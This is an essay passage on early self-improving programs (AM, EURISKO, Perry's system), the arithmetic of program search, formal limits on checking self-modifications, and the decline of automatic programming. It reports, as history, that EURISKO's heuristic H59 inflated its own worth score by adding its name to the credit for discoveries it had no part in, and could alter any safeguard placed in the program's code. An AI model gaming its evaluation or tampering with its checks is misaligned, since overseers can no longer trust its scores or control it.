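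AM chose what to do next from an agenda, a list of tasks such as "fill in examples of sets". Each task had reasons in its favour and a rating based on them. AM took the highest-rated task and ran the heuristics that belonged to the concept in question or to its more general relatives. One of the 243 heuristics Lenat had written was to look for examples of a new concept, and another was to make a more general version of any concept that had few examples. A heuristic could fill a slot, add tasks to the agenda or create a concept, and then AM went back to the agenda.

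Numbers came out of this process by an odd route. AM looked for examples of equality and found very few, since two lists picked at random are hardly ever the same. It therefore loosened the definition, which in simplified form was:

```
equal(x, y) = if x or y is empty then (both are empty)
              else head(x) = head(y) and equal(tail(x), tail(y))
```

The last line contains two conditions, one on the heads of the lists and one on their tails. Without the condition on the tails, the program tests whether two lists begin with the same element, which isn't very interesting. If the condition on the heads is removed instead, the program tests whether the lists have the same length, because it steps through both together and succeeds if they end at the same time.

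AM then applied Canonize, an operation Lenat had supplied. Canonize takes a loose test and a strict one, and looks for a way to rewrite objects so that two of them pass the loose test exactly when their rewritten forms pass the strict one. With equal length as the loose test and equality as the strict one, it replaced every element with the same mark, so (A B C) and every other list of three things became (T T T). These rows of marks were AM's numbers. Joining (T T) to (T T T) gives five marks, so an operation for combining collections became addition once AM restricted it to numbers.

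AM reached multiplication in several ways. A heuristic about studying inverses then led it to divisors, and it sorted numbers by how many they had. Only 1 has a single divisor. The numbers with two are the primes, and those with three turned out to be the squares of primes. AM then conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way. It also produced a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

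AM couldn't prove any of this. It recorded a conjecture when its examples fitted, and at least one was false. It conjectured that numbers whose product is a perfect square must be perfect squares themselves, which 2 × 8 = 16 disproves. A user also helped during its runs by giving the new concepts their familiar names and supplying faster ways to compute square roots and divisors.

After about 200 discoveries, AM began defining concepts with one example or none, such as numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets didn't suit number theory. He added some new heuristics, but the share of good concepts rose only slightly.

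AM improved itself in a limited sense. It could use each concept it kept to build later ones, much like the stored formula in the octal example. But its heuristics didn't change during a run, so it never got better at choosing what to try.

### Why small edits to Lisp produced mathematics

Lenat first thought AM had failed because it couldn't find new heuristics for the subjects it opened up. Several years later he had a deeper explanation, which also accounted for AM's success. *EURISKO* describes AM as an automatic programming system. It searched through short Lisp programs and treated each one it made as the definition of a mathematical concept. This often worked because Lisp is closely tied to mathematics, and common mathematical ideas can be written as very short Lisp programs.

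His example is "set of sets", whose definition tests that something is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for a list of lists, which is another sensible concept. AM could make this change without understanding what sets or lists are for. Lenat and Brown built on the same idea in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

As AM made concepts out of other concepts, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. In a program that long, many of the pieces depend on each other. For example, a test that a list isn't empty may only protect a later step that takes the list's head, so deleting the test produces a program that crashes. AM was still making the same kinds of edit, but far fewer of them led to anything useful. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked much more like a fluke.

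This is more convincing than Lenat's first explanation because it accounts for both AM's good start and its stall. But he had worked it out from the same runs it explains, and he admitted that this was circular. He could have tested it by rewriting the starting concepts in a clumsier language and checking whether AM did worse. Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures.

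Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna made a more basic complaint in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984). They argued that AM's techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance, which gave other researchers little to build on. This matters for AM's discovery of numbers, which relied on Canonize. Unless readers can see exactly what Canonize and the heuristics around it contained, they can't tell how much of the discovery Lenat had put there himself.

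Lenat responded to criticism of AM in his paper with Brown. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* traces some of the critics' misunderstandings to the informal pseudocode in Lenat's thesis. Some of AM's methods may therefore be less obscure than critics charged, but the pseudocode also supports their complaint, because it makes it hard for readers to judge how general those methods were.

### Heuristics that change heuristics

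Lenat began planning EURISKO in 1976. He wanted it to discover heuristics as well as concepts, so he stored both in frames and let the heuristics work on each other. If EURISKO found better heuristics, it could use them to look for more.

For a long time the results were terrible. A heuristic had an IF part, which specified when to use it, and a THEN part, which specified what to do. Many of these parts contained more than a page of Lisp, so edits to them failed for the same reason as edits to AM's later concepts. Over about six years, Lenat and his colleagues broke the parts into dozens of smaller slots. For example, many heuristics printed something near the end, so the group moved those commands into a new slot just for final printing. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce good heuristics again.

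EURISKO also created new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found. When it worked on circuits, a slot called Parts filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. EURISKO split it into separate slots for gates, wires and other kinds of part.

The best example of a heuristic improving the search for heuristics began with a mistake. EURISKO had used a heuristic called H12 many times, and another heuristic recommended generalizing successful ones. EURISKO generalized H12 by changing an AND to an OR in the quick check for whether it might be relevant to a task. The new version passed this check much more often than the original but was actually relevant no more often.

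EURISKO deleted the failed version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented it. Some of these were much too broad, such as one against changing the main connective in a slot. EURISKO therefore gave each heuristic only some chance of being followed and recorded how well each one worked. The heuristic against replacing AND with OR in an IF slot became permanent, along with a variant of one of the others. This is a small but real case of recursive self-improvement, since the change made EURISKO less likely to waste time on bad changes to itself.

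Another of EURISKO's own heuristics, H59, was useless but looked valuable. EURISKO gave everything in its memory a worth between 0 and 1,000, and H59 quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. In fact, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable new conjecture. This cheating was hard to prevent, because the heuristics had access to all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard that Lenat might add. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it.

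On another occasion, EURISKO created a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics. That heuristic was one of the first it eliminated, which solved the problem.

### The Traveller fleets

EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a science fiction war game. For the 1981 national championship in San Mateo, California, each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships. A ship had about 50 parameters, such as armour, fuel and weapons. With ten possible values for each, that makes 10^50 possible ships, and far more possible fleets.

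Lenat, who had never played the game, described it to EURISKO in 146 new concepts and gave it a starting fleet of twenty large ships. This fleet was close to the best design according to the game designers' computer model, and to what most of the other players brought.

EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle, and compared the winner with the loser. It then wrote rules that would have picked the winner and checked them against earlier battles. If several rules fit those battles too, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated more battles to decide between them. The surviving rules guided the next changes. EURISKO also found a more general heuristic, that the right choice in this game is almost always close to an extreme but not at it.

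EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle at the tournament, the opponent started with 20 ships, lost five in the first exchange of fire and sank about 15 of EURISKO's. After four exchanges, the opponent had one ship left and EURISKO had 46.

The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. EURISKO found this design by accident, when a lifeboat kept surviving a simulated battle after the rest of its fleet was gone. If a battle went badly, the tiny ship could stay and defend while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could effectively start again. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the final, the opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

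Lenat admitted that EURISKO had mostly found loopholes in the rules and had learned little about real naval design. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Lenat also gave EURISKO a lot of help. It ran for about 1,300 hours, and every morning he went through the night's results, removing heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding the ones he liked. He divided the credit for the win 60 to 40 in his own favour, and said neither could have won alone. This can only be a guess, because he reports no run in which EURISKO worked without his help.

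The 1982 contest is better evidence of self-improvement. The organizers changed the rules to remove the oddities that EURISKO had found, and Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only about a week before the event. A week would not have been enough to find a winning fleet in the first year, but most of the general heuristics from 1981 still applied. EURISKO used the "nearly extreme" heuristic to quickly design a ship with almost no defence. This ship became an important part of the new fleet, and EURISKO won again. The organizers threatened to end the tournaments if it won a third time, so Lenat withdrew it.

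If Lenat was right about the timing, EURISKO had become faster at one problem by working on an earlier one. It's also possible that he had become better at helping it.

### Circuits, animals and EURISKO's own code

EURISKO spent about ten times as long designing three-dimensional microchips, with help from the Stanford professor James Gibbons. It first worked with basic materials and electric fields and quickly rediscovered well-known devices, including a common type of transistor. Lenat pointed out that these devices had short descriptions in the language he had given it, so this was the same kind of success as AM's.

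Gibbons decided that the group was working at too low a level, and they switched to designing paths for the current. Almost immediately, heuristics about symmetry produced a compact device that computed two logical functions at once, and the group used it as a building block in later designs. About one in every 500 plausible candidates was interesting, but not all of the interesting ones were practical. Johnson mentions a memory cell that would work most efficiently on a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist in it.

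EURISKO did less well in mathematics, where AM had begun promisingly. In about 500 hours, it examined a thousand new concepts. Of these, 200 were interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. One was that if EURISKO was going to use an inverse function even once, it was usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. But none of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to mathematics. Lenat thought that earlier mathematicians might have left little to find by such simple methods, or that he had organized EURISKO's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

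In a simulation of evolving animals, EURISKO recorded which changes tended to occur together in the animals that did better. It then made those changes together in later generations, for example giving one animal thicker and whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears at once. Lenat reports that the animals made almost no progress when mutations were random and rapid progress when heuristics guided them. EURISKO had clearly improved its own method of search, at least for this simulation.

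EURISKO had much more trouble with its own code. Lisp has two tests for whether things are the same. EQUAL compares the contents of two structures, while EQ only checks whether they are the same object in memory, which is faster. EURISKO found that anything that passes EQ also passes EQUAL, and began swapping the two in its code. Most swaps from EQUAL to EQ caused bugs, and most swaps the other way were useless, but a few improved the program.

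Lenat had also represented EURISKO's main control loop as frames, so that EURISKO could change how it chose topics and tasks. Every such change caused bugs, so although EURISKO could improve some of its rules, it never improved the procedure that applied them.

### Perry's two copies

Lenat intervened so often that it is hard to know what EURISKO's changes would have achieved without him. Perry's design was simpler and judged each change by a score. *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (Finney, 1999) summarizes Perry's account, in which the program improved other systems by altering them, measuring the results, and using heuristics to decide what to alter next. Perry made two identical copies and set one to work on the other.

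In Perry's system, the working copy of the program altered the heuristics of a second copy and then tested it on a problem, such as the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). The second copy had a fixed amount of time, and its score depended on how good its answer was. After a while, the system replaced the working copy with the improved one, and the process began again.

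Perry hoped each new version would be better at making the next, so that the program's abilities would grow exponentially. In practice, the improved version might find a few more changes, but after two or three rounds it could find none. Finney thought the program had got stuck in one small part of the search space, and that each improvement may also have made it harder to improve.

This was self-improvement, but it isn't clear that it was recursive. The original copy might also have found the later improvements if it had run longer. A direct comparison would settle this, but Finney doesn't mention one. The test was also only an indirect measure of what Perry wanted, since a copy that is better at planning routes isn't necessarily better at improving programs.

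The result is weak evidence about more capable systems, because Perry had deliberately started with a very simple program that had few techniques and could make only limited changes. In 1999 he hoped to try again on faster computers.

### How much did EURISKO achieve?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, called EURISKO perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He was impressed that its heuristics could change even the heuristics that changed other heuristics, but he thought it had stalled because its improvements didn't lead to enough further ones. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, started from his claim about the program's sophistication.

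Sceptics argue that Eurisko's changes to itself were trivial and that Lenat could easily have made them by hand. They also argue that Traveller was a formal game that Lenat had fully described to the program, so winning it was a success for machine learning and not for self-improvement.

The sceptics are largely right about the changes to EURISKO itself. The rule about AND and OR and the swaps between EQ and EQUAL were minor. Breaking up the long IF and THEN parts of its heuristics helped EURISKO most, because this made useful edits to them possible. Lenat and his colleagues had started that work themselves, and EURISKO contributed only later.

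But their argument about Traveller is too strong. A program that keeps what it has learned and then does better on a new problem has improved itself in the ordinary sense. Some sceptics also say that EURISKO won in 1982 with much the same strategy as in 1981. Neither fleet had large weapons, but Lenat describes the 1981 ships as mostly slow and heavily armoured, and the 1982 ships as mostly fast and unarmoured. Yudkowsky's judgement, made by 2009, is easier to defend as a description of EURISKO's design than of its results.

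The evidence that EURISKO stalled is also weaker than the evidence that AM did. Lenat's paper reports disappointing results in mathematics, but it doesn't describe a general decline like AM's, and it ends with plans for more work on circuits. Hall and Yudkowsky both treat EURISKO as having stalled, but there is no published figure for it comparable to the fall in AM's share of good concepts. Lenat went on to Cyc, a huge collection of everyday knowledge. According to White_Flame in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, he originally meant it to assist EURISKO.

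For decades nobody could check EURISKO's results directly, because Lenat didn't release the code. The post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* raised the possibility that the program was like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it, and said that nobody had seriously tried to confirm Lenat's results. This overlooks the work Haase described in *Discovery Systems* (1987). He had been rebuilding Lenat's work at MIT as the basis for his own program, CYRANO. Haase was realistic about Lenat's work, and remarked that AM's early promise had not produced a generation of automated super-mathematicians.

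The code turned up in November 2023, after Lenat's death. A programmer called White_Flame noticed that Lenat's thesis named AM's files, searched for them, and found them in SAILDART, an online archive of files from Stanford. Files for EURISKO and Traveller were there too. The archive had kept Lenat's files behind a password while he was alive. White_Flame then published AM's code. *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, by the same programmer, quotes the thesis on the computer AM needed, which had about 256,000 words of main memory. Lisp took up more than half of that.

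Another programmer then got EURISKO running with almost no changes in Medley Interlisp, a version of the Lisp system that Lenat had used. seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for doing the same. So EURISKO was a real program that still works, and people can now study the main loop that had puzzled readers of Lenat's papers. But neither programmer reports repeating the Traveller or circuit results. The recovered program may not be the version that won at Traveller, since Lenat ran those battles on Xerox machines and these files come from Stanford. The most useful experiment would be to give EURISKO the 1981 Traveller rules and run it for 1,300 hours without anyone deleting its bad heuristics.

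## Why does program search stall as programs get longer?

AM and Perry's program both improved quickly and then almost stopped. Hall called AM's ceiling "search-limited" but gave no figures. Some arithmetic shows how such a ceiling arises and how much its height depends on the search method.

### Trying every program

Suppose a programming language has *k* symbols. There are *k* choices for each place in a program, so there are *k*^*n* programs of length *n*, and every extra symbol multiplies the search space by *k*. With 20 symbols and a computer that tests a billion programs a second, trying every program of a given length takes this long:

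| Length | Number of programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 million | 0.003 seconds |
| 10 | 10^13 | 2.8 hours |
| 12 | 4 × 10^15 | 47 days |
| 15 | 3 × 10^19 | 1,000 years |
| 20 | 10^26 | 3.3 billion years |

A faster computer lets the search reach only slightly longer programs. With *k* symbols to choose from and a budget of *N* tests, the search can cover programs up to length log *N* / log *k*. If *k* is 20, a computer a thousand times as fast adds log 1,000 / log 20, or about 2.3 symbols, to that length. The complexity ceiling is the maximum length that a given method can search within a given budget.

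The number of programs overstates the difficulty, because more than one of them may do the job. In the octal example, four of the 216 formulas are ways of writing 8 × *a* + *b*, so trying formulas in random order takes about 43 attempts on average to reach a correct one, rather than the 108 it would take if only one were correct. The difficulty depends on the share of candidates that work. If that share keeps falling by a constant factor with each added symbol, search still faces a limit on program length, though a somewhat higher one. Lenat and Brown attributed AM's stall to a fall in this share as AM's definitions grew.

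### Partial credit

If a test could check whether the first 10 symbols of a 20-symbol program were right before the rest existed, the search would find each half in at most 2.8 hours. The whole program would take under six hours instead of 3.3 billion years.

*Chapter 8*, a set of lecture notes on the work of Herbert Simon, who studied organizations and problem solving, describes a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who learns nothing until the door opens needs 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If each dial is faulty and clicks at its correct setting, the burglar needs an average of only 50 attempts per dial, for a total of 500.

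Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, made a similar point about evolution with a story about two watchmakers. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and telephone calls keep interrupting them. One must start over after each call. The other builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one, so he loses only a little work. If there is a 1% chance of a call while either man adds a part, Simon estimated that the first takes about 4,000 times as long. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, so stable units still save a lot of time, though Simon warned against taking the number seriously for biology. Hall later inferred that evolution must have some technique that keeps reducing the search as organisms become more complex. Stable intermediate forms are a plausible candidate.

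Partial credit can speed up a search even when most of it is misleading. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes a tree of choices that branches in two at each of 100 levels, with the solution at the end of one of the 2^100 paths. Halfway down there are 1,000 clues, only one of which is on the path to the solution. An algorithm that finds all the clues and then searches below each one needs about 1001 × 2^51 steps, roughly half a trillion times fewer than 2^100.

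A search can only build on intermediate steps that its test can detect, and a partly correct program often shows no detectable progress. Half of a sorting program, for example, usually crashes or returns something that looks no better than the output of a random program.

### A good guide

A system can also save work by guessing well. Suppose a guide predicts the next symbol correctly 90% of the time when the earlier symbols are right. The chance of writing a 20-symbol program correctly is then 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the system succeeds after about 8 tries on average. A heuristic is a crude guide of this kind, and a language model can be a much better one.

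Even with this guide, the number of tries grows exponentially, though much more slowly. A 100-symbol program takes about 38,000 tries, and a 200-symbol program takes 1.4 billion. In the 10^13 tries that blind search needs to reach 10 symbols, a 90% guide reaches about 280 and a 99% guide about 3,000. Cutting the guide's errors to a tenth therefore raises the maximum program length about tenfold, whereas searching a thousand times faster with the 90% guide adds only 66 symbols.

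These figures assume that the guide is equally reliable everywhere, but a single bad prediction can make the search much longer. Levin tree search, which Orseau and colleagues build on, tries partial programs in increasing order of their length divided by the probability the guide assigns them. It finds the solution within a number of steps roughly equal to the solution's own ratio, where a step adds one symbol. For the 20-symbol program, this is about 165 steps. If the guide assigns the right symbol a probability of one in a million at just one point, the bound becomes roughly a million times larger.

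Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) put the difficulty of search at roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the program's length and breadth is the number of likely choices at each step. Their system, *DreamCoder*, tries to solve a set of programming tasks and adds pieces of code that its solutions have in common to a library. The library makes programs shorter but adds choices. To guide the search, DreamCoder also trains a neural network to predict which parts of the library a new task needs, which reduces the number of likely choices.

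After six rounds on a set of 109 list-processing tasks, DreamCoder could write a sorting program with five calls to its library, and found it in under ten minutes. Written in the original operations, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute force would take more than 10^72 years to find it. DreamCoder had improved itself by reusing parts of its earlier solutions, which let it find much longer programs. But this depended on people supplying easier tasks whose solutions contained useful parts.

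### Levin's universal search

Another method works for every problem with a checkable answer. In the simplest case, there are two programs and nobody knows which is faster. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, explains that running both at half speed, and stopping when either finds the answer, takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone.

Leonid Levin extended this to all possible programs. He recalls being excited by Andrei Kolmogorov's work on measuring information by the length of programs, and noticing that a similar construction gave a search algorithm that was optimal up to a constant factor. There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all have equal shares of the computer's time. Levin's search gives a program of *l* bits a share of 2^−*l*, so each extra bit halves the share. It checks every output and stops at the first correct one.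 As *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* points out, the search is only effective if the check is fast.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the guarantee as

*T*(search) ≤ 2^*l* × *T*(best solver)

where *l* is the length of the best solver in bits. The factor stays the same however large the problem is, which is a remarkable result for a method that knows nothing about the problem. But the factor is also the old search space in another form. Twenty symbols from an alphabet of 20 carry about 86.4 bits, and 2^86.4 is 10^26. If the best solver has that length and takes one second, the guarantee allows universal search 3 billion billion years.

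Given unlimited time, Levin's search can therefore find programs of any length for problems of this kind, but it doesn't increase the length that can be reached in practice. *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes the plain method as unusable because of such constants, and credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first practical versions. He gave the search easier problems before harder ones and let it reuse parts of earlier solutions.

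Achille and Soatto showed that, at best, such experience halves the time needed to find a solution for each bit of information that past data contain about it. Sixty useful bits would reduce a factor of 2^86 to 2^26, or about 67 million. They also proved that the number of halvings can't exceed the complexity of the process that generates the problems, measured as the length of the shortest program for it, so experience with problems from a simple source can speed up the search only to a limited extent.

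### Three explanations of a stalled self-improver

Self-improvement adds a further complication because each success changes the program that does the next search. Finney gave two explanations for why Perry's program stalled.

One explanation is that the program has reached a local optimum, where every change the system can try makes it worse, even though much better programs exist. Suppose an improvement needs two edits, and either one alone breaks the program. A system that tests only single edits will reject both and stop. A system that also tests pairs can escape, but 1,000 possible edits make about 500,000 pairs, so each round takes about 500 times as many tests. Whether a program is at a local optimum depends on which edits the system can try, so a system with a different set of edits may still be able to improve it.

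Finney worried that people might be stuck in the same way as Perry's program. People can easily see that a simple program is stuck, but they may have no way to tell whether they are stuck too.

His other explanation was that each improvement also made the program more complicated, and so harder to improve. Finney defined "intelligence gain" as the rise in ability divided by the rise in complexity. If a program becomes 10% smarter each time it becomes 20% more complicated, its gain is 0.5. After five such steps it is 1.6 times as smart but 2.5 times as complicated, so its complexity is growing faster than its ability. If it becomes 50% smarter for 25% more complexity, the gain is 2, and after five steps it is 7.6 times as smart and only 3.1 times as complicated. Finney saw no reason for the gain to stay constant, so a program could improve for a long time and still reach a point where its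 gain falls below 1.

This is a useful way to think about the problem, but Finney had no measurements of Perry's program to put into it. It also assumes that a program becomes harder to improve in proportion to its total complexity, but EURISKO became easier to improve when its heuristics were broken into small slots, even though this gave it more parts. How much code has to change at once, and how much else depends on that code, may matter more than the program's total size.

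Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re*, a reply sent the same day, thought Finney's explanations were too general for what was probably a simple program. He argued that Perry's program had a limited set of heuristics, which applied to few problems and could make only certain improvements. Once it had made those, it might work faster, but it couldn't improve in any new way. Yudkowsky explained EURISKO's stall in the same way. More speed would only have given Perry's program the same results sooner, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue played better when it ran faster.

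Perry hoped faster computers would help, so the two disagreed about something testable. Finney's explanations also lead to different predictions. If the program was at a local optimum, new starting points or larger jumps should have helped. If complexity was the trouble, simplifying the program after each round should have helped. If Yudkowsky was right, only new heuristics or new kinds of problem would have helped. Finney's message reports no experiments of this kind. Yudkowsky's account needs the fewest assumptions for such a small program, and Achille and Soatto proved a related formal limit. In all three accounts, the limit depends on what the program starts with and how it searches.

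Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, returned to the question using a number, *k*, much like Finney's gain. Like Turing, he used an atomic pile as an illustration, in which *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For self-improvement, *k* is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement starts a chain of two, counting itself. If *k* is 0.9, the chain has ten, and if *k* is above 1, it can keep growing.

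The most pessimistic position Yudkowsky laid out, which he called the "intelligence fizzle", rests on the size of search spaces. If exponentially more work brings only a steady gain, an AI that invests work *w* gets back log *w*, and reinvesting this gives log(*w* + log *w*). If *w* is a million, the AI first gets back 13.8, and reinvesting that raises the return by about 0.00001. Yudkowsky presented this as one possible case and went on to argue for much faster growth.

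The fizzle argument is correct for a system that uses its gains to test more candidates. It is weaker for one that uses them to improve its guide, since going from 90% to 99% accuracy raises the ceiling on program length tenfold. The arithmetic doesn't show how hard that improvement is to achieve, and the difficulty probably varies from one kind of program to another.

### Von Neumann's threshold

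John von Neumann described an older form of the same puzzle in lectures from 1949, published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He noted that two contradictory statements both seem obvious. One is that organisms reproduce and their descendants have become more complicated over time. The other is that a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes. A machine that builds another must apparently contain a full description of it and rules for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last.

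He answered that machines below some critical size can only build simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complicated as themselves, and the process can become explosive. By "complication" he meant roughly the ability to do difficult things, but he admitted that he couldn't yet define or measure it. For machines made of one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, though the number depends on how one defines a part.

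A machine can get past the threshold if its description is kept separate from the machinery that uses it. One component can build any machine from its description, and another can copy descriptions. If this pair is given a description of itself, the builder makes a new pair and the copier makes a new description, which together form a complete copy of the original. The machine uses the description both as instructions to follow and as text to copy, so the description doesn't have to contain an endless series of descriptions of itself. If someone adds another device to the description, the offspring will have that device and pass it on.

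This removes the argument that a machine can never build anything more complicated than itself, but it doesn't explain where a better description comes from. Perry's program could replace one copy with another, but it stalled because it couldn't find any more changes worth copying. It relied on the computer's existing ability to copy files, so it wasn't self-reproducing in von Neumann's full sense, but even a fully self-reproducing machine would have to search for better descriptions.

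Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that self-improving AI may have a similar threshold. They hypothesize that a system can keep improving by itself only if it can obtain and use a sufficiently complete description of the part it is trying to improve. They have no numerical measure of this, and they describe it as a candidate necessary condition. It would be a requirement on a system's design, so if one design failed to meet it, another might.

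### What no program can check

The theory of computation sets limits that hold for every method. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. In 1953 Henry Rice generalized the result to any property that depends only on what a program computes, unless every program has the property or none does. Being better than the current version is usually such a property.

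*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows what this means for a system that checks each proposed change to itself. In the paper's simplest case, a program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. The current version scores 0, and someone claims to have a checker that always reaches a decision and accepts every real improvement and nothing else.

No checker can correctly decide, for every candidate program, whether it is an improvement. Given any checker, we can construct a candidate that runs the checker on the candidate's own code. If the checker accepts the candidate, the candidate prints 0, so it is not an improvement. If the checker rejects it, the candidate prints 1, so it is one. The checker is wrong in both cases. The result also holds for randomized checkers that must be right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate.

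Moser and colleagues say that their theorems "do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur". A checker that rejects every change never accepts a bad one. A more useful checker accepts only changes that come with a proof of improvement. If its proof system is sound, it accepts no bad changes, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. A person working alone also could not judge every possible program, yet people still improve software.

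The guarantee holds again if the checker has a fixed time limit and a finite list of candidates, because it can run each candidate up to the limit and compare scores. The troublesome candidate no longer works, since it would have to run the whole checker within the limit, and the checker takes longer than that. But the guarantee now covers only the score within the time limit. For example, a program might solve ten tasks, all too slowly to count. Each new version solves one more of them quickly but loses the ability to solve another. After five accepted changes, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

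Another absolute limit is on what a program could ever compute. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a system that rewrites itself, whether at ten levels or a thousand, stays within the class of functions it could compute in principle at the start, because an ordinary program could simulate the whole process of rewriting. But this class contains everything that any computer can do, given enough time and memory, so a program can become vastly more capable without leaving it. DreamCoder's sorting program was in the class all along, even as the time needed to find it fell from 10^72 years to ten minutes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in taking a result of this kind to mean that internal revision alone can't produce the jump in ability that people often expect from self-improvement.

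## Why did automatic programming decline after the early 1980s?

The arithmetic of search explains why a single program may stop improving, but not why a research field would decline, since researchers can try other methods. Hall dated the decline of automatic programming to soon after 1980. Records from the following decade suggest that researchers gave up the original goal around then, but continued to work and receive funding for roughly another ten years.

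### What declined, and when

In 1975, Robert Balzer still hoped to make programmers unnecessary. *Imprecise Program Specification* (Balzer, 1975) described a project at the University of Southern California for experts in other fields who couldn't program. They would explain a task to the computer in their own terms, and it would produce a precise specification that they could run and test. At first a programmer would write the final program from that specification. Later an automatic optimizer would do it, "eliminating, ultimately, the need for programmers".

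By 1983, Balzer, Cordell Green (who had built QA3 and led PSI) and three others had drawn up a 15-year plan for the US Air Force. Their *Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* (Green, Luckham et al., 1983) proposed an assistant for teams of over a hundred programmers working for years on military systems of more than a million instructions. The five deliberately left out fully automatic program synthesis and specifications in ordinary English. They argued that a person with a machine's help can always implement a more abstract language than the machine can compile alone, so insisting on full automation would mean settling for less abstract specifications.

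Martin Feather, a member of Balzer's group, took the same position in *Specification and Transformation* (1984). He called the work "automated, not automatic" and didn't expect a machine to turn any but the most trivial specifications into programs by itself in the near future.

So Hall's date is about right for the original ambition but too early for the research. Balzer (1985), in *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, wrote that his group had been at work for nearly 15 years and would soon release its test system to other researchers. Benner and White (1987), in *The Knowledge-Based Software Assistant*, reported that the Air Force had begun the first of three rounds of contracts for its planned assistant. Sunderhaft (1990), in *4th Annual Knowledge Based Software Assistant Conference Proceedings*, collected the papers from the project's own annual conference. Chase and Reubenstein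 (1992), in *An Assessment of KBSA and a Look Towards the Future*, found that contractors had built prototypes of most parts of the assistant, but not those for testing and documentation, and that the second phase was starting.

By 1985, automatic programming was a small subject, at least at the main conference on artificial intelligence. dblp's *9th IJCAI 1985* lists two sessions on it with seven papers, compared with six sessions and 28 papers on expert systems, which imitate a specialist's judgement with hand-written rules. ML Anthology's *IJCAI 1985* gives a total of 263 papers, so automatic programming made up less than 3% of the conference. This is a slight undercount, because at least three other papers about analysing or improving programs appeared under different headings, including one by Charles Rich, whose work was central to the field. A single year can't show whether the share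 was falling, and nobody seems to have published counts for a longer period.

### Nobody can write a complete specification

In the "cocktail party" version of automatic programming, the user supplies a specification and the system returns an efficient program. This works only if every program that meets the specification is acceptable to the user. Rich and Waters argue that no real specification is that complete, using a cash machine as their example.

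Specifying a cash machine completely is harder than saying that a customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and an amount, and receives the money. Someone must also decide what each screen looks like, where the bank keeps the passwords, how to protect them from its own staff, and how quickly the machine must respond. A complete specification would also list every possible customer error and every possible fault in the machine, the bank's computer or the telephone line, with the right response to each. The bank would also want a program that is cheap to write, fast to run and easy to change, and it would have to trade these goals off against each other.

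Even a legal contract, to which people sometimes compare specifications, can't settle everything in advance. Rich and Waters argue that contracts work only when both sides act in good faith, and that either side can always cheat without breaking the letter of the agreement. A program-writing system therefore has to make sensible assumptions about whatever the user hasn't mentioned.

Even the octal function has this problem. Its English description doesn't specify what to do with a number too large for the computer to store. Suppose the user settles this by having the function return −1, which it already returns when the input isn't an octal number. Later the user decides to allow negative numbers, so −1 may now be either an error or a correct answer. A good assistant would point out that this small change conflicts with the earlier decision, but a system that just implemented each new specification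 would not.

A more formal specification doesn't necessarily help. Rich and Waters also wrote out the octal function in logic. The result is precise but takes several lines of nested conditions. They admit that a reader can't easily see that it describes the value of an octal number, so a user could approve such a specification and still get the wrong program.

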